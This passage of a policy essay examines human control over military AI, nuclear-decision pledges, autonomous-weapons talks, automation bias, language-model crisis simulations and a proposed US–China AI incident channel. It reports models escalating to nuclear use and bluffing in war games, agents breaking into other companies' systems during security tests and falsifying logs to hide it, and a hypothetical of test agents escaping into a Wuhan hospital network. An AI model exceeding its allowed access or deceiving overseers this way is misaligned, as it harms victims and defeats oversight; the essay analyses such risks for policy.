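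Its stricter demands concern testing and permission. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing. If its behaviour changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, testers must examine it again.

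Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

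Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a machine learning model can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next one, which makes repeated testing difficult. They would keep the full review but place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that much of the evidence exists before the formal review begins. This should save time when delays come from discovering problems late, but it won't shorten the tests.

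The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover an AI agent that shut down a power grid, or the chatbot in the Chinese ship case. It also exempts some supervised systems from the senior review if they defend ships or bases against sudden attack. Several of the best-known fatal errors involved defensive systems of this general type.

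In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says AI must be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervision than to approval. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the existing senior review as in force.

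In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to cover future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the planners were describing the future.

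The Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after troops received it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because an officer cannot reliably override a system that nobody is watching.

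### Pledges on nuclear decisions

Human control is easiest to promise for nuclear weapons, because the states that own them have few obvious reasons to let a machine order a launch. It is harder to apply that promise to nuclear command, control and communications, the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use, because AI could enter that system at many points before anyone makes a decision.

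Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary echoed the White House's statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The pledge included no way to verify compliance.

A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which goes further. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both the Biden–Xi statement and an older British and French policy. The wording matters because each covers a different part of the system.

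| Source | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The decision, the warnings behind it and the carrying out of the order |
| Resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight" | The whole command, control and communications system |

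Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and warns a president of incoming missiles, with no analyst in between. If the president then orders a launch, the state has complied with the wording of the Biden–Xi pledge but broken the British and French policy, because no human controlled the warning that informed the decision.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported the text, although four had already promised much of its substance. They had worded those promises themselves, and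 other states had not demanded that they publish anything or account for their whole warning network.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an account that went well beyond nuclear weapons. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as telling CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

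A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing which lorry to hit, whereas a rule about major operations might cover only the order to begin the campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who only receives a copy of the order is involved without controlling it.

The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's report in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That sentence does not mention military operations, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement between them. Beijing has therefore not publicly accepted the specific limit that Bessent described.

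News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That older formula does not address AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or who would monitor it. The Biden–Xi statement was narrower, but it is firmer than the Trump–Xi understanding because both governments described it in matching terms.

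### The talks on autonomous weapons

Support at the United Nations for rules on autonomous weapons has been large and fairly steady. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), those for 2025 from the United Nations, and those for 2026 from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
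|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The United States joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026 it voted against the text with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China keeps its position deliberately ambiguous by favouring a binding agreement once "conditions have matured".

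The Assembly dealt with other military uses of AI in resolution 80/58, which passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It set up informal exchanges in Geneva on the opportunities and dangers of these uses and on proposals for norms. Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, while China neither voted against it nor abstained.

Any treaty on autonomous weapons would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's expert group finished three years of work in Geneva on 5 September 2026. Its report says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to design and development, ethics,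 predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The loss of predictability may be the most serious of these. A commander who relies on preset limits controls a weapon only if they can predict how it will behave. If a text requires human control but not predictable weapons, a state can claim control by setting limits that the weapon may not stay within. American officials could answer that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and that the US directive requires realistic testing. But that directive binds only the United States, which can change it.

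At the convention's review conference in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. After five days, the conference gave experts two years to prepare an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Delegates settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an accord (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026) after some objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

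Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, A News reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects can't be adequately predicted, and restrictions on the rest. The experts' new mandate is to develop an instrument, while the previous one required only a set of elements for it. The conference kept the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can still block whatever the experts write.

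The separate Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits were meant to avoid this problem by asking only for voluntary endorsement. Around 60 countries, including China and the United States, backed the call to action from the 2023 summit in The Hague. China did not endorse the document agreed in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

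### When a person was in charge

In a few cases from military history, a machine gave a warning or a classification and a person had to decide how to respond. These cases show how much depends on what that person knows, how much time they have, and whether they can really refuse.

#### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket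 flames.

Petrov controlled the warning, but he had no control over the weapons. Other officers and checks stood between his report and a launch order, so he may not have prevented a war single-handedly. The Biden–Xi pledge is too narrow to cover a role like his. Petrov's job was to inform the decision, so a government could replace him with software and still keep a human in charge of "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

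#### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

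Approval in its strictest form failed here because Rogers, who had the authority to refuse, was relying on false information and had little time to question it. The machine's data were more accurate than the crew's reading of them, so the case is evidence against the assumption that a human check always makes a system safer.

#### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's electronic identification was not working, and the battery's crew had poor communications with other units and about a minute to respond. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

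On 2 April another battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). The battalion ordered the battery to bring its launchers to readiness. Nobody ordered it to fire, but the system was in an automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself. The missiles hit an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

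The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had formal authority to approve firing, but it had almost no independent information and no time to seek any. The officers in the April case thought they still had to decide whether to fire, but they had already made that decision. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. Better training might have helped, but it could not have supplied the missing identification signal.

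### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of relying on a machine's advice despite having reason to doubt it. In the 1999 laboratory study *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event that the instruments clearly showed. Students without the aid caught 97 per cent of those events, while students with it caught only 59 per cent.

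Students in a flight simulation may behave differently from officers doing military tasks. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more.

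If soldiers behave similarly, a brief introductory course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course would, but a sample of the public cannot show whether they do. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they did not trust AI blindly, and that their trust varied with the system's purpose and with human oversight. He asked about hypothetical systems, however, and officers who say in a classroom that they would be cautious may behave differently after a tool has been right 200 times in a row.

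Institutions can change these habits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a CSET paper, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can fire automatically, but the two services built different training and command practices around them, and the Army put more faith in the automation. Human control therefore depends on the organisation as well as the machine, and an outsider who knows only that a person sits at the console can tell little about how much control that person has.

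### Crises played by language models

A model that advises a commander also has tendencies of its own, which researchers have tried to measure by having models play national leaders. In the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, lasting 329 turns in all.

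In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, sent a public signal and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had intended, which happened in 86 per cent of the games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to give way or surrender, even when it was losing, and threats led to escalation more often than compliance. The models also bluffed. Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It was restrained in open-ended games and usually lost them, but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

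Earlier experiments with weaker models had also found a tendency to escalate. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each in simulations where copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, and the study is now mainly useful as a sign that the tendency did not begin with Payne's scenarios.

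The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis over Taiwan, with the models simulating the experts' teams. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices, though real people with those traits would probably choose differently.

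Payne's study had no human comparison group, so the 95 per cent figure does not show whether models are more warlike than people. Human players also use nuclear weapons in some war games, where nobody dies. A model may recognise the exercise as a game, and a menu with many steps up to nuclear war encourages players to escalate. The percentage depends on these design choices and is not an estimate of how often a real crisis would go nuclear. No government has announced that it will let a model decide alone whether to escalate.

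The simulations are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's advice. An experimenter can run the same crisis with and without a deadline, which is impossible with a real crisis. If a model becomes much more aggressive as time runs out, a defence ministry has good reason to keep it away from urgent decisions until testers understand why. The danger would be greatest where a leader already trusts the model, has little time, and receives no option to back down.

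### Pledges and measured risk

The cases and experiments give critics of human-control pledges considerable evidence. A person who accepts whatever the machine reports adds little to the decision beyond being someone to blame if it goes wrong. The machine may also be more accurate than the person. In a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The *Vincennes* crew's misreading of correct data supports that argument, although the false alarm from Petrov's satellites counts against it.

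A short calculation shows how both points can be right. If an early-warning system sends an officer *f* serious false alarms a year, and the officer believes each one with probability *q*, the officer will pass on an average of *f* × *q* false alarms a year. The numbers below are invented.

| | False alarms a year (*f*) | Chance the officer believes one (*q*) | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
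| Old system | 1 | 1 in 100 | One every 100 years |
| AI, with an equally sceptical officer | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | One every 500 years |
| AI, with a trusting officer | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | One every 50 years |

The AI system makes 80 per cent fewer mistakes in both cases, but it makes the world safer only if the officer stays sceptical. If its good record leads the officer to trust it, the world becomes more dangerous. All three rows meet a pledge to keep a human in the loop, so meeting the pledge does not show that an arrangement is safe.

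In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan (2024) suggest borrowing from the safety rules for nuclear power stations. States would set a numerical ceiling on the risk of an accidental launch and judge any use of AI by whether the whole system, including the people in it, stayed below that ceiling. This would allow AI that reduces error and rule out nominal human checks.

The yearly risk of an accidental nuclear launch is hard to estimate. Nuclear-armed states have gone about 80 years without one, but even if the risk had been constant, that record would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above roughly 4 per cent a year. Anyone who wants to show that the risk is below one in a million has to calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts, and such calculations easily miss failures that nobody thought of. Probably nobody had estimated the chance of a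 training exercise leaking into the live American warning system before it happened in 1979. AI adds failures that are even harder to list in advance.

A numerical ceiling would also be hard to share with a rival. Governments are unlikely to hand over the data behind their calculations, since the data would reveal weaknesses in their warning networks, but two presidents can state a pledge on human control in one sentence. Unlike a ceiling, the pledge may also give officers a reason to refuse when a superior wants to automate their part.

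A government could combine the two approaches by keeping the pledge for launch decisions, extending it to warnings as Britain and France have done, and judging its own systems by measured risk. It could start by measuring *q*, which requires neither a treaty nor a rival's consent. Exercise planners would insert false warnings that look real to the officers on duty, keep them isolated from the live network, and count how many the officers believe before and after the AI system is introduced.

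## Confidence-building measures and the US–China incident channel

When American computers showed a Soviet attack in November 1979, officers could check their own satellites and radars. In principle, they could also have asked Moscow. A rival's answer is useful only if it arrives in time and the recipients can believe it. Governments have been trying to meet both conditions since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

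### How a measure that limits nothing can help

Suppose a navy plans to test a missile. If it tells its rival the day before where and when the missile will fly, the rival's radar crews will expect the launch. Without the notice, they could mistake it for the first shot of a war. The notice is a confidence-building measure that changes what observers are likely to conclude about the launch without changing the missile itself.

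Once such notices are routine, a missing one is also informative. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but that a departure from expected behaviour can give early warning of it. It also concedes that states can easily abandon these measures and that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

The notice also has to reach the people who might mistake the launch for an attack. On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody passed the message to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket fell into the sea.

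### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent telegrams home through Western Union, and Khrushchev had one message read out on Moscow radio because the usual channels were too slow. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened that August.

The memorandum dealt mostly with equipment. Each government ran a terminal in its own territory and gave the other teleprinters that could print its alphabet. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Leaders sent written messages in their own languages. They wrote instead of speaking because a spoken conversation is easier to misunderstand and leaves less time to think. The link was for use in an emergency, but the memorandum did not define the term.

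The hotline had its first serious test during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, and worked as a confidence-building measure should. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of the crew. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders in the area could easily have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson therefore used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt.

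Leaders can use a hotline to threaten each other as easily as to reassure each other. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

War on the Rocks reports that Washington also used the link during the 1973 war to prevent miscalculation. But the most dangerous message of that war came through the Soviet ambassador. On the night of 24 October he telephoned Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and read out a letter from Leonid Brezhnev warning that Moscow might send troops to the Middle East alone. The United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces, before it replied.

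The hotline's contribution to peace is hard to establish. Neither government has published a full list of its uses, and governments that badly want to avoid war are more likely both to build a hotline and to settle their crises. The *Liberty* message is better evidence than the general record because the specific misreading it was meant to prevent is easy to identify.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

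By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were harassing each other regularly. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which their governments signed in Moscow in May 1972. It set rules for how captains should behave when their ships met.

Ships watching a rival's formation had to stay far enough away to avoid endangering it. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. They had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each navy normally had to give three to five days' warning of exercises that might endanger others. The two sides exchanged complaints through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review them.

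Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact had ended. The agreement could help captains who wanted to avoid a collision, but it could not prevent one that a government had decided to cause. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

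It probably succeeded partly because its scope was modest. Naval officers settled problems among themselves without asking a president for a decision, and they could discuss the facts because both crews had seen the encounter. In an AI incident, however, the government whose company's agents caused it may know less about it than the victim does.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline was for leaders and emergencies. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for more routine communication, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Staff on duty around the clock exchange messages in set formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

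The centres' routine traffic has included more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches. The treaty expired in February 2026. Notification can therefore survive a political break that ends limits on weapons, perhaps because both sides would immediately lose something if it stopped.

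In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. Technical teams would share data about malicious software, the risk reduction centres would relay questions about incidents that worried either government, and a telephone line would connect a White House official with a counterpart in Moscow. The second measure matters most for AI because it let the victim of an intrusion ask about it instead of waiting for the other side to admit it.

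Obama used this system on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia denied any part in the interference and still does. The channel was built to clear up accidents, but the American complaint was about a deliberate act.

### Calls that nobody answered

Beijing and Washington have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on Hainan Island. US officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no answer. In August 2022 Beijing suspended the military hotline over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023,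 after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore the military hotline but rarely used it.

Analysts usually explain the silence in two ways. Chinese officials below the top cannot say much until party leaders have settled on a position, which takes time. Many Chinese strategists also dislike arrangements that make American patrols near their coast safer, because they want the patrols to stop. Only the first explanation applies well to AI accidents. Beijing has no interest in leaving escaped American software in Chinese networks, but its officials may still need hours or days to get permission to speak.

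Confidence-building measures can also fail because a state ignores them, as Russia did with the Vienna Document. Under the document, European and North American states exchange data about their armed forces and must answer within 48 hours when asked about unusual military activity. In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops gathering near its border. Russia did not reply, and it invaded later that month. In 2023 it announced that it would also stop sharing data about its forces under the document. The Vienna Document did not prevent the war, although in hindsight Russia's failure to reply was a warning of it.

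### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold another round before Joe Biden left office. Biden and Xi did, however, make their statement about nuclear decisions that November.

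Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by a US president in nine years. It produced new boards for trade and investment, but its outcomes on technology were vague. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

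Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries a few days earlier.

The American side proposed the incident channel. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry later said that He and Bessent had set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations and held its first session during the talks of 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments then agreed on a channel at the summit.

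On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent's remarks about human involvement in military decisions followed a day later, but none of these events established that the incident channel had opened.

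The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said that the two teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. By 5 December there was no clear public confirmation that the session had taken place, and no published result. It may have taken place without an announcement, but people outside the two governments cannot yet attribute any results to it.

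Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Sky News Arabia, 2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, either government could suspend it as part of the dispute if the truce collapses, as Beijing suspended the military hotline in 2022.

The two countries' armed forces hold separate talks. At the September summit the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. A working group of defence officials first met on 2–3 November in Washington to prepare a memorandum on the subject. Neither government has explained which channel officials should use if an AI incident hits a military network.

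### What the two governments wrote

The American text below is from the White House fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is from *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published in English by Xinhua, the state news agency.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "super intelligence" | "artificial intelligence" |
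| The dialogue | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish" | "agreed to establish" |
| What it is for | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |

Apart from the name of the technology, the texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated them line by line. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing and the channel as still to come. Neither text defines an incident, sets a time limit or names an office to run the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted the same gaps and added that the White House had not given a starting date or said what information the two sides would share.

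Even the meaning of "incident" is less settled than the table suggests. In Chinese-language coverage, a caption on Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the business magazine Caixin, uses a general word for events, whereas United Daily News describes a channel for major emergencies. Journalists chose these words, but a diplomat could defend either reading. A quiet theft of hospital records might not count as an incident under the narrower reading.

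The governments also frame the agreement differently. Beijing has long wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, while Washington prefers a short list of dangers and a way to warn about them. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new arrangement was closer to the American approach. Without disputing this, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, restated the preference for the UN and said that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent said the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

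### AI agents break into a Chinese hospital

A hypothetical incident illustrates what the channel would have to do. An American company is testing how well agents built on its model can find flaws in software. Although nobody at the company has told them to leave the test environment, the agents break into the network of a large hospital in Wuhan, steal passwords, copy patient records and start to interfere with the scheduling of operations.

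Parts of this have already happened elsewhere. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. According to LB.ua, Google, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems during security tests.

#### Who notices first

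If an AI system running in American data centres broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital would probably be the one to detect it, if anyone did. Hugging Face found its own intruders, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Australian hack. Chinese investigators would see stolen passwords and traffic from American data centres, which they would also expect from an attack by American intelligence.

A channel that carries only warnings from the agents' country of origin would therefore carry nothing when a warning was most needed, because Washington would have nothing to report. Beijing has to be able to ask Washington, "Is this yours?", as Moscow and Washington could ask each other after 2013. Bessent proposed mutual notification, and neither published text mentions questions.

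#### Who has to tell the government

Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour, so officials in Beijing could know about the intrusion the same evening.

American developers have far longer to report a critical safety incident. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York's will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California shortens its limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

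| Event or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Missile flight between the United States and Russia | About 30 minutes |
| Report by a Chinese infrastructure operator | 1 hour |
| Answer to a question under the Vienna Document | 48 hours |
| Report by a developer in New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| Report by a developer in California | 15 days |
| OpenAI's discovery of the Australian intrusion | About two months |

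The state deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. If a company needed 60 days to find the intrusion and then took the full 15 days California allows, the authorities would hear about it on day 75, or on day 63 under New York's rule. Faster detection would save much more time than a tighter deadline.

Under both laws, the report also goes to state officials, who have no channel to Beijing, and some incidents fall outside the laws. California counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developers. The Wuhan intrusion might not qualify until a patient was hurt. State legislators were not writing rules for a diplomatic crisis, but these limits leave the federal government without a reliable source of facts. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the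 consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents.

If Beijing asked about an incident first, Washington could telephone the main developers instead of waiting for a report. Each developer would need somebody on duty who could search its records and answer within about an hour. Even that may not be enough when the agents belong to a customer. A developer can watch its own tests closely, but it may see only part of what a customer's agents are doing, and nothing if the customer runs an openly available model on its own machines.

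#### What should trigger a call

The experts who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds for a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Wuhan case, Triolo's threshold would require a call when the agents first gained access, while Chan's might not require one until they disrupted the operations.

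Triolo's threshold gives earlier warning but would cover many trivial break-ins, and staff who receive 40 minor notices a week will learn to ignore them. Under Chan's threshold, the first message might arrive after the victim had started planning a response. The 2013 arrangement suggests a way to avoid both problems. Technical staff would exchange brief notices about any cross-border intrusion by agents, and senior officials would hear only about the harmful ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

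#### Who calls whom

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are the obvious contacts because they lead the dialogue, but they can't be on call around the clock. They also lack the technical staff to determine whether a log is genuine. Triolo suggests that technical staff for the channel could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

At least two US offices could plausibly run the channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows frontier models and the people who build them, but it was not set up to handle crises. The State Department's risk reduction centre has decades of practice in sending careful messages at any hour, but no particular knowledge of AI. It would probably be sensible for the State Department's centre to send the messages and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help write them. China would need an office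 whose staff may reply without waiting for the Politburo, and judging by past experience, that will be harder to arrange.

#### What would make the message believable

A bare denial from Washington would be weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would issue one too. To be convincing, a message must be one that an innocent government is much more likely to send than an attacker is.

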